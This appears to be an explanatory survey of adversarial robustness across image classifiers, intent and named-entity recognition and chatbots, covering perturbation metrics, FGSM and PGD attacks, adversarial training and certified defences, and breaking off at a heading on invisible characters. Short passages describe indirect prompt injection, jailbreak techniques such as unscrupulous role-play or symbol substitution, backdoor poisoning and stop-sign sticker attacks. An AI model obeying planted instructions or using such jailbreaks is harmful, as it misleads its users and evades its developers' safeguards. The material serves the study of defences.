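# Adversarial robustness of chatbots, intent recognition, named entity recognition and image recognition under input perturbation

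## Input perturbations and the four kinds of model

An input perturbation is a limited change to a trained model's input, made without changing the model. It may be a typing error in a message, a reworded question, an unfamiliar name in a news sentence or a slight shift in the colours of a photograph. Robustness research measures how often a model's answer is wrong after such a change. Much of the field developed around images. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*, date the first attacks on deep neural networks for text to 2017 and explain why the image methods did not carry over directly. Pixel values are continuous, so a change can be too small to see, whereas words are discrete, so replacing one is visible and can change the meaning of the sentence.

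### What goes in and what comes out

An image recognition model takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a score for each label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes attacks on such models, including face recognition services that verify identity, a commercial phishing detector that examines images of web pages, and road sign classifiers.

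An intent recognition model assigns a user's message to one of a fixed set of intents, which are tasks such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. Voice assistants and customer service systems use it to determine what the user wants done. Snips, a collection of requests to voice assistants that is widely used in this research, has 7 intents, with 13,084 requests for training and 700 for testing, according to *A Survey on Spoken Language Understanding* (2021). ATIS, a collection of flight enquiries, has 21 intents in its training data.

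A named entity recognition (NER) model finds the names in a text and gives each a type. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, give the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", in which U.N. is an organisation, Ekeus a person and Baghdad a location. In their data, from a 2003 competition, each word gets a tag: O if it is outside any name, I plus a type if it is inside one, and B plus a type if it starts a name that directly follows another of the same type. NER is used in information extraction, which converts running text into records that software can search. Dialogue systems use a similar technique, slot filling, which marks the parts of a request that a task needs. The types depend on the task, so a music assistant would mark "Bob Dylan" as an artist, while a news tagger would mark the same name as a person.

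A chatbot receives a message, often with the conversation so far, and returns a reply or carries out an action. Developers build chatbots in two quite different ways.

### "Play a song by Bob Dylan"

*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) illustrates both tasks with the request "Play a song by Bob Dylan". The intent is PlayMusic. "Bob" and "Dylan" each get the slot label artist, and the other words each get O. According to *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues, 2019), the intent determines which API (the interface through which one program uses another) the system calls, and the slots supply the arguments of the call. So the assistant calls the music service with the artist set to Bob Dylan, and a song starts.

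If the user speaks the request, more stages come first. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial system in which an acoustic model turns sound into probabilities for speech sounds, a language model turns those into likely sentences, and a language understanding component extracts the intent and slots. A dialogue manager then replies or acts, for instance by switching on a light. Because each stage works on the output of the one before, an error by the acoustic model can lead to an action that the user never asked for, a risk that Coucke and colleagues point out.

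A chatbot of this type consists of separate models and rules that connect them to actions. The alternative is a single large language model (LLM), a text-generating model that carries out a task described in its prompt. The LLM receives the user's message along with the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and both interprets the message and writes the reply. It can also take actions. NIST describes agents in which the LLM selects an external tool and fills in the details of the call. For the Dylan request, an LLM might produce the call to the music service in one step, with no separate intent label or slot tags to inspect.

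In the chain of models, every stage has a correct answer, so a tester can see which stage failed. An LLM can word a correct reply in many ways, so the tester must either set a task with a known answer or have a person or another model judge the reply. The categories also overlap somewhat, because a developer can prompt an LLM to return only an intent label, and the same LLM may then appear in tests of both intent recognition and chatbots.

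### Three measurements under one name

Researchers use "robustness" to mean average performance under natural noise, worst-case performance under attack, or performance on unfamiliar but valid inputs. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Natural noise is perturbation that arises without intent to cause failure. Sengupta and colleagues list seven kinds that are common in live dialogue services: misspellings, unusual capitalization, abbreviations, synonyms, paraphrases, punctuation and changes of word form. One of their examples is "Book a flite from San Jose to NYC". A tester produces such variants without considering the model's responses, then reports the share that the model still gets right. This result is an average, and it is reliable only to the extent that the tester's noise matches the noise users make.

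An attack searches for a variant of the input that makes the model fail. Zhang and colleagues write an adversarial example as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original input and δ the change. The distance between the two inputs must stay below a limit, D(x, x′) < ε, and the model's output must differ, F(x′) ≠ F(x). In a targeted attack, the output must be one particular wrong answer t, so that F(x′) = t. Text needs a further condition, label preservation, which means that the correct answer must be the same before and after the change. For example, "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" look like paraphrases but belong to different intents in the data that Einolghozati and colleagues used, so giving them different labels is not a mistake.

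A model's average accuracy under perturbation can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Suppose that every message in a test set allows 100 different one-letter typing errors, and that an intent model fails on two of them for each message. The model would score 98% if the errors were chosen at random, but 0% against an attacker who can try all 100, even though the limit on the size of the change is the same in both tests.

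Published terms do not always distinguish between these. Einolghozati and colleagues call their test set "adversarial" but say they use the term broadly, since they did not design the sentences to fool the system. They generated paraphrases automatically, for example by translating sentences into Czech or Spanish and back. They then sampled only from the paraphrases that changed the model's predicted intent, and had people relabel the sample. The score is neither a worst case, because nobody searched for the worst paraphrase of each sentence, nor an average over paraphrases, because the selection removed most of those the model handled well.

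Inputs can be unfamiliar but valid without being altered. A user may ask for an artist whose first record came out after the developers collected their training data, or a photo may show a familiar object from an odd angle. There is no original to compare with and no limit on the size of a change, so the tester compares scores on two different sets of inputs, which may also differ in difficulty. Some tests mix the two designs. Replacing "Bob Dylan" with the name of an obscure singer is a perturbation in form, since the rest of the sentence and all the labels stay the same, but a failure may be due more to the unfamiliar name than to sensitivity to small changes.

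### Poisoned data and planted instructions

A perturbation reaches the model after training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker damages the model before anyone uses it, by inserting or modifying training examples or by tampering with the model's parameters. NIST classifies attacks by this difference in timing and calls an attack on a trained classifier evasion. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that also involves the later input. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels, so that the model learns to connect the patch with the wrong label and later misclassifies any image that has the patch. The patch on a new image looks like a perturbation, but it works only because the attacker altered the training data.

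Planted instructions are a problem for LLMs in particular because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel. A sentence on a web page that a chatbot is summarising can therefore act as a command. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The attacker controls the web page or document and need not be the user. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a new demand. The added text counts as an injection regardless of its length or how close it is in meaning to the surrounding text.

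Jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot past the restrictions on its output, are harder to classify. Some techniques in NIST's list, such as asking the model to play a character without scruples, add new material around the request. Others swap synonyms or replace letters with symbols without changing the substance of the request. The correct response to these altered requests is still a refusal, so they fit the definition of adversarial examples.

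### What an attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters and can use them to calculate which changes to the input will push the output towards an error. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what the model returns. Some services return a confidence score for each label, which lets the attacker notice that a change has helped before the label changes. Others return only the label, which gives the attacker less to guide the search. NIST reports that recent black-box methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by training a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and trying the resulting inputs on the real target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker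 has partial knowledge of the system, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. It justifies white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a model against the strongest opponent. A poor white-box result is therefore evidence of a weakness in the model, but it does not by itself show that a service is in danger if its parameters are private. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone can mount the white-box attack. At the other extreme, the user of a music assistant may see only which song starts to play, and not the intent label or the slots.

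### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. An attack can miss failures, so true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the reported figure. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

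Attack success rate usually means the share of inputs the model originally gets right for which the attack finds a change that makes it err. With that definition, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). For example, a model with 98% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 49%. In jailbreak tests, attack success rate commonly means the share of forbidden requests that the chatbot answers, so this formula doesn't apply.

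Accuracy suits image and intent recognition, where each input has one answer. A text may contain several names or none, so NER and slot filling use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's predicted entities that are correct, and recall is the share of the entities in the text that the model finds. F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of entities correctly predicted, wrongly predicted and missed. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder count a predicted entity as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and slot filling follows the same rule.

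Suppose someone mistypes the Dylan request and the model now marks only "Bob" as the artist. The model has missed the one entity in the reference, "Bob Dylan", and has made one wrong prediction, "Bob". It has found no correct entities, so F1 for the sentence is 0, although five of the six words carry the right label. The model still predicts the correct intent, PlayMusic, so intent accuracy for the sentence is 100%.

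Testers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating F1. The table lists several possible outputs for the Dylan request. The last column gives F1 for a set of ten requests with one artist each, assuming the model gets the other nine exactly right.

| What the model marks | Correct | Wrongly predicted | Missed | F1, this request | F1, ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
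| "Bob Dylan" as artist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| "Bob" as artist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| "Bob Dylan" as album | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| "Bob" and "Dylan" as two artists | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |

A model that finds half the name thus scores worse than one that finds nothing. Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, objected that this rewards a system for leaving out uncertain entities. On English data from the 2003 competition, his own system missed 118 entities and marked 120 that did not exist. It gave 472 the wrong type, 102 the wrong boundaries and 75 both, so nearly three quarters of its errors were counted at least twice. Ortmann (2022), in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, rescored the output of a German NER system so that each such error counted once, which raised its F1 from 85.05 to 88.80.

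On clean text, the scoring rule does little to separate the two tasks. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) reports intent accuracy above 99% and slot F1 around 98% for the best systems on Snips. The rule can matter more under perturbation, because a typing error that shifts the edge of a name counts twice against the entity score and may not affect the intent score. A larger fall in F1 than in intent accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that the entity model is more fragile. Some testers use a stricter score for the whole request, exact match, which requires the intent and every slot to be right, so "Bob" for "Bob Dylan" counts as a failure. The baseline model of Einolghozati and colleagues reached 87.1% exact match on unaltered requests about weather and alarms.

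## Image recognition and changes too small to see

An image reaches a model as a list of numbers, so an attacker can alter all of them slightly and measure exactly how far the result lies from the original. Finding an adversarial example then becomes an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a maximisation:

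max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label of the image x, θ stands for the model's parameters, the norm ‖δ‖ is the size of the change δ, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size, as before. L is the loss, which the model is trained to reduce. It is lower when the model gives the correct label a higher probability.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most image research uses one of two norms. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single input, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²). Researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so one brightness step in a standard 8-bit image is 1/255. An L∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker shift every red, green and blue value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range.

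The same numerical limit allows different changes under the two norms. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Changing every input by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5, which is common for this data, allows a change of only 2.3/255 per input if the attacker spreads it evenly, but it also allows the attacker to change one input by half its full range if the rest stay the same.

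Neither norm measures what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance under both, although the picture looks the same. A limit can also be too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an L∞ limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. For images, preserving the label therefore depends on the tester choosing ε small enough that nobody would relabel the result.

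### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL is a list with one number per input, giving how fast the loss would rise if that input grew. The attacker runs the image through the model, calculates the loss, and works backwards through the network to get the gradient. FGSM then uses only the sign of each number, adding ε to the input if the sign is positive and subtracting ε if it is negative. An L∞ limit lets each input change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so if the loss changes linearly with the inputs, the best attack changes every input by the full ε.

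Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That ε is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection that researchers usually test with 1,000 classes.

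FGSM takes a single step, which relies on the loss rising linearly, but the loss stops doing so over longer distances. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM produced an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet for values of ε, the allowed perturbation size, from 2 to 32. Making ε sixteen times larger therefore gained the attacker very little.

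Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

1. Start at a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every input by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Apply the projection Π, which pulls any input that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
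5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 8 brightness steps and moved 2 at a time. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to find out how much the starting point matters. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

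An ordinary model has almost no resistance to such attacks. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with a refined version of PGD. The network's accuracy fell from 94.36% on clean images to 49.09% at an L∞ limit of 1/255, 4.86% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this vulnerability by the way linear models add up their inputs. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of inputs. A common input size for ImageNet models is 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, which gives n = 150,528. With m = 0.01 and a change of one brightness step per input, the score moves by

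(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

In a model that chooses between two labels using the standard logistic formula, a shift of 5.9 divides the odds of the correct label by about 365. If that label's probability was 99%, it would drop to about 21%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If each input goes up or down by 1/255 with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weights have absolute value 0.01, the typical change in the score is (1/255) × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the change an attacker can cause. A classifier can therefore label a photograph correctly despite camera noise far stronger than the adversarial change that makes it fail.

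The argument also explains why very simple models fail. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which logistic regression doesn't have.

The linear account is less complete as an explanation of deep networks. Most of these networks divide the input space into regions and are linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated where those regions begin and end, and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different ones. The path between them also crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction, the opposite of what the linear account assumes. Nor does the number of inputs alone determine how vulnerable a model is, because a model with more inputs may also have a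 larger gap between the right label's score and the next-highest score. Finally, the account doesn't explain why training would attach weight to patterns that mean nothing to a viewer.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why such small changes can fool a model in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, including faint patterns in photographs that predict it well but that people don't notice. On this account, an adversarial change replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another, so a photograph that still looks like a dog to people can contain good statistical evidence of a cat.

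Their main experiment tested this directly. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, with dogs marked as ships and trucks as frogs. A new network trained only on this data classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images could not have taught it to do this, so the small changes must have carried patterns that also occur in real photographs.

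The experiment shows that some adversarial changes carry useful information, but it doesn't establish whether all of them do. It is compatible with the linear argument, which concerns how small contributions add up to a large one, because the experiment concerns why the model responds to those contributions at all.

### Attacking through a substitute

Both accounts predict that an adversarial example made for one model will often fool another, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights and patterns. A black-box attacker can exploit this transfer by building the attack on a substitute model. The attack's success depends heavily on the substitute.

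Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it got 87.3% of clean images right. They then attacked it with seven steps of PGD, using gradients from three different networks. With the network's own gradients, accuracy fell to 50.0%. With gradients from a separately trained copy that had received the same defensive training, it fell to 64.2%. With gradients from a copy trained without the defence, it fell only to 86.0%, so the network would have seemed nearly immune to an attacker who knew its architecture but not its defence.

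Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on an undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on a defended one, while examples made on the defended network caused a 40.9% error rate on the undefended one.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The attacks so far assume that the attacker can edit the file the model receives. Someone who wants to fool a camera has to change the object itself, and printing or a change of light would erase a shift of one brightness step. Physical attacks therefore allow visible changes. A patch attack can change a small region in any way but must leave the rest of the image unchanged. This still preserves the label, because people recognise the object despite the patch.

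The change also has to work from many viewpoints, so the attacker maximises the average loss over a range of simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. This keeps the pattern from depending on one exact arrangement of pixels.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the method to road signs. They trained a classifier on images of American signs and, with full access to it, designed black and white stickers to make it classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from a range of distances and angles. The classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. They then filmed the sign from a moving car and tested every tenth frame. The attack succeeded on 84.8% of the tested frames.

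This is strong evidence that an attack can still work when seen through a camera, but weaker evidence that it would fool a car, because the target was a classifier that labels pictures of signs. A vehicle must first find the sign in a wider scene, and it can combine many frames, map data and other sensors.

### Blur, fog and compression

For images, natural noise includes blur, sensor noise, fog, poor contrast and compression. ImageNet-C, a standard test, applies such corruptions to ImageNet photographs at several strengths. Many of the altered images look far worse to a person than adversarial examples do.

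*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an average failure rate of 26.2% on ImageNet-C across 36 models. ResNet50, an older network still used as a common baseline, failed on 39.3%. The largest version of DINOv2, a family of models that learn from unlabelled images, failed on 9.6%. The smallest version failed on 28.3% after training on the same 142 million images, so model size appears to matter a good deal. A large training set alone does not guarantee a low failure rate, since one SigLIP model trained on 22 billion images failed on 37.5%.

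A model that copes with most bad photographs can still fail on almost every photograph altered by a strong attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy, used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy. Nearly all the models without special defensive training fell below 10% accuracy.

Training on random noise does not close this gap either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on digits with random changes of up to ε per pixel. Their error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, close to the 89.4% of a network trained without noise. Random changes almost never point in the direction that causes errors, so they give the network little training against attacks that do.

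### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. Mądry and colleagues put it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters to keep the average loss (E, taken over the training images) low under that attack. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD on every image against the current model, then updates the parameters using the altered images and their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues'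 experiments.

Their wider CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. The adversarially trained version classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Network size mattered, because a small network trained on the same strong attacks assigned every image to one class, although ordinary training on the same architecture produced a working classifier.

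The quality of the attack used in training matters just as much. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples, which cut the error under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. When larger changes are allowed on CIFAR-10, however, a network can learn to recognise the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes without becoming robust to anything else. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on FGSM examples had 61.58% robust accuracy at 4/255. At 8/255, the same method produced a network with 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Testing this network only with FGSM could have missed the failure.

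### Defences that failed

Many published defences have a related flaw. A gradient-based attack uses the model's gradient to find changes that fool it. If a defence makes the gradient vanish or change erratically, the attack stalls and the measured accuracy rises, but an attacker can still find adversarial examples by searching in another way. Researchers call this gradient masking.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, was set up to separate real progress from overestimates of this type. It tests every model in the same way with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that includes a black-box method. This method needs no gradients, so masking alone does not defeat AutoAttack. In the late 2020 edition, a peer-reviewed defence from the 2019 computer vision conference ICCV had 89.16% clean accuracy and 0.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another, from the 2020 machine learning conference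 ICLR, had 93.79% and 0.26%. Both were about as easy to break as the undefended model in the same list, which had 0.00% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training held up much better. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% on the leaderboard, close to the 45.8% they had reported. Even when a model has some real robustness, its scores can differ widely between attacks. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting* scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

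AutoAttack, a standard test, is not tailored to any particular defence, whereas an attacker who knows how a defence works can design an adaptive attack around it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a toolkit for automated robustness testing, therefore screens models for signs of masking before the main test. One of its thresholds is set on the difference between white-box and black-box results. *Beyond Accuracy* relays the criticisms that AutoAttack alters images enough for a detector to spot them easily and that its results depend on image resolution.

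### Guarantees from random noise

Testing a classifier against known attacks cannot prove that no better attack exists. Certified defences try to provide that proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works for any classifier, including very large ones.

The system makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each and classifies all of them. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The system returns the label that wins the most votes. If the attacker moves the original image a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. The share of votes for each label can therefore change only by a limited amount. When the winning label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the winner cannot change within an L2 distance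 of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. Whatever attack anyone invents, no change smaller than 0.64 in L2 can alter the label for this image.

The system can only estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and each answer takes a great many runs of the model. The radius is also small for large images. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over 150,528 inputs is less than half a brightness step per input. An L∞ attack with a limit of 4/255 can change the same image by an L2 distance of about 6.1, which is far outside the certified region. More noise would enlarge the radius for a given vote but make the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues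 certified the correct label for 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5.

### The best scores so far

Progress against AutoAttack has been slow and fairly steady. The best CIFAR-10 model in late 2020 had 65.87% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255, about 22 points above the 2017 model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The newest dated from 2024, and the best scores were these:

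| Images | Norm and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

The last column is the attack success rate, calculated from the two accuracies. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, and its attack success rate is about twice as high at the same limit. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a rate close to CIFAR-10's, but the two rates are not directly comparable because ImageNet's limit is half as large.

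The method of Amini and colleagues, which modifies a network after adversarial training, holds all four records. Many intermediate values in a network are close to their average, and the method replaces them with the average itself, on the theory that such small variations help an attacker more than they help the classifier. On ImageNet, this raised the best score from 59.56% to 62.12%.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the method masks gradients, so the history of failed defences is relevant. They checked the method in two ways on a small CIFAR-10 network. Under a black-box attack that uses no gradients, accuracy still rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also built an adaptive attack that avoids changing the values that the method would flatten. Under this attack, the modification raised accuracy from 51.56% to 53.56%, slightly less than the 53.89% under ordinary PGD. Most of the gain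 therefore looks real, at least on the small network. They did not report the adaptive attack for the record-holding models, so the last two points or so of those records are less certain than the rest. The underlying networks had already reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 through adversarial training.

Robust models are still less accurate on ordinary images. The best ImageNet model without adversarial training reaches 91.0% clean accuracy, against 78.80% for the most robust one. Some of that difference comes from the choice of network, but when Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 7.92 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. A service that rarely faces attackers would therefore make substantially more everyday mistakes by using a robust model.

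### Models that match images to words

The leaderboard models choose from a fixed list of labels learned in training. CLIP and similar image-text models instead convert an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers that can be compared. To classify a photograph, the developer writes a phrase for every possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the phrase that best matches the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples for the new labels. Chatbots that accept pictures often use the same kind of image encoder.

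Broad training on images and captions has not made these models resistant to attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy was 64.42% on unaltered images and 4.90% under attack. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples with a standard loss raised accuracy under attack to 30.39% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 45.58%. The attack then overturned about a third of the model's correct answers, down from more than nine in ten. These scores are not directly comparable with the ImageNet record because the labels and test conditions differ.

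That drawback is one reason researchers look for defences that leave the model's parameters unchanged. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) distinguishes methods that retrain the model from methods that adapt the prompt or the individual test image, and notes that adversarial training from scratch takes prohibitive computing power at this scale. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) adjusts how the image is compared with text. An attack pushes the image's list of numbers away from those of all sensible labels, so the method first removes the part of that list that corresponds to no label text. Under PGD this improved accuracy by an average of 6.7% on ImageNet and its variants, while accuracy on clean images stayed high.

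Attacks on CLIP's text input can also make it fail. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used such attacks and found that adversarial fine-tuning of the text encoder raised robust accuracy on text classification by more than 9.9 points for every model and dataset tested.

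## Changing a sentence without changing its meaning

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is often trained further for a single task. It has about 30,000 tokens, and its smaller version uses 768 numbers for each. The vectors are continuous, so an attacker with access to the model can calculate a gradient for them, just as for pixels. But a small step along that gradient almost never ends exactly on another token's vector. The resulting vector may well fool the model, but the attacker can't produce it by typing text.

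Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, get around this by rounding. They search for a small shift e* in the vectors that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, then pick the real word whose vector lies closest to the shifted point, choosing only from a list S of acceptable substitutes:

x′ᵢ = the word w in S with the smallest ‖(eᵢ + e*ᵢ) − e_w‖

Most words stay the same because the original is still the closest. Rounding can also undo the attack, since the nearest real word may lie in a less harmful direction, so the method repeats both steps many times. On a BERT model that predicts the star ratings of reviews, it cut accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% while replacing fewer than 5% of the words.

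Rounding does not ensure that a sentence keeps its meaning. A tiny change to a sentence can alter the correct answer, as when "Turn the heating on" becomes "Turn the heating off", whereas a faint change to a photograph does not. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library of attacks on natural language processing (NLP) models, describes two substitutes for a limit on pixel changes. Some attacks require the altered text to look much like the original, as it would with a typing error, and others require it to have the same meaning.

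### Letters, words and whole sentences

*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) sorts text perturbations into eight kinds and applies each to the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

| Level | Change | Example | Typical effect on the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Typing error | "swet adn playful" | The tokenizer splits the unfamiliar spelling into shorter pieces |
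| Character | Similar-looking letters | "ŝmârt" | Odd pieces or an "unknown" token, unless the tokenizer strips accents |
| Character | Similar sound | "romentic" | Shorter pieces, as with a typing error |
| Word | Synonym | "naughty" for "playful" | One familiar word replaces another |
| Word | Word that fits the context | "teleplay" for "comedy" | One familiar word replaces another |
| Word | Different ending | "watched", "comedies" | A related token, or an extra piece for the ending |
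| Sentence | New structure | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." | Most tokens change or move |
| Sentence | Irrelevant addition | "True is not False." at the end | The original tokens stay and new ones follow |

After a character-level change, the model has to recognise a word from fragments it has rarely seen together, whereas a word-level change gives it whole words, though often rare ones. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, counted word occurrences in a training set of news articles. The words that one attack removed had a median of 736 occurrences, and their replacements had a median of 18. Some examples in the table are also doubtful. "Naughty" is not what the reviewer meant by "playful", and the restructured sentence isn't grammatical.

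Chen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy falls when one searches for a bad variant of each sentence. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to tell positive from negative film reviews, and made at least 100 variants of each of 1,000 test sentences. The model got 95.3% of the unaltered sentences right. With random typing errors at the lowest rate tested, its average accuracy over all variants was 90.1%, but it got every variant right for only 35.5% of the sentences.

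Chen and colleagues then placed the errors in the words that most affected the model's output. The average fell to 71.7%, as expected, but the worst-case figure was 66.3%, much higher than under random errors, so a targeted attack is not always a stronger test. They suggest that the targeted attack explores fewer variants because it alters only certain words.

### Characters that nobody sees

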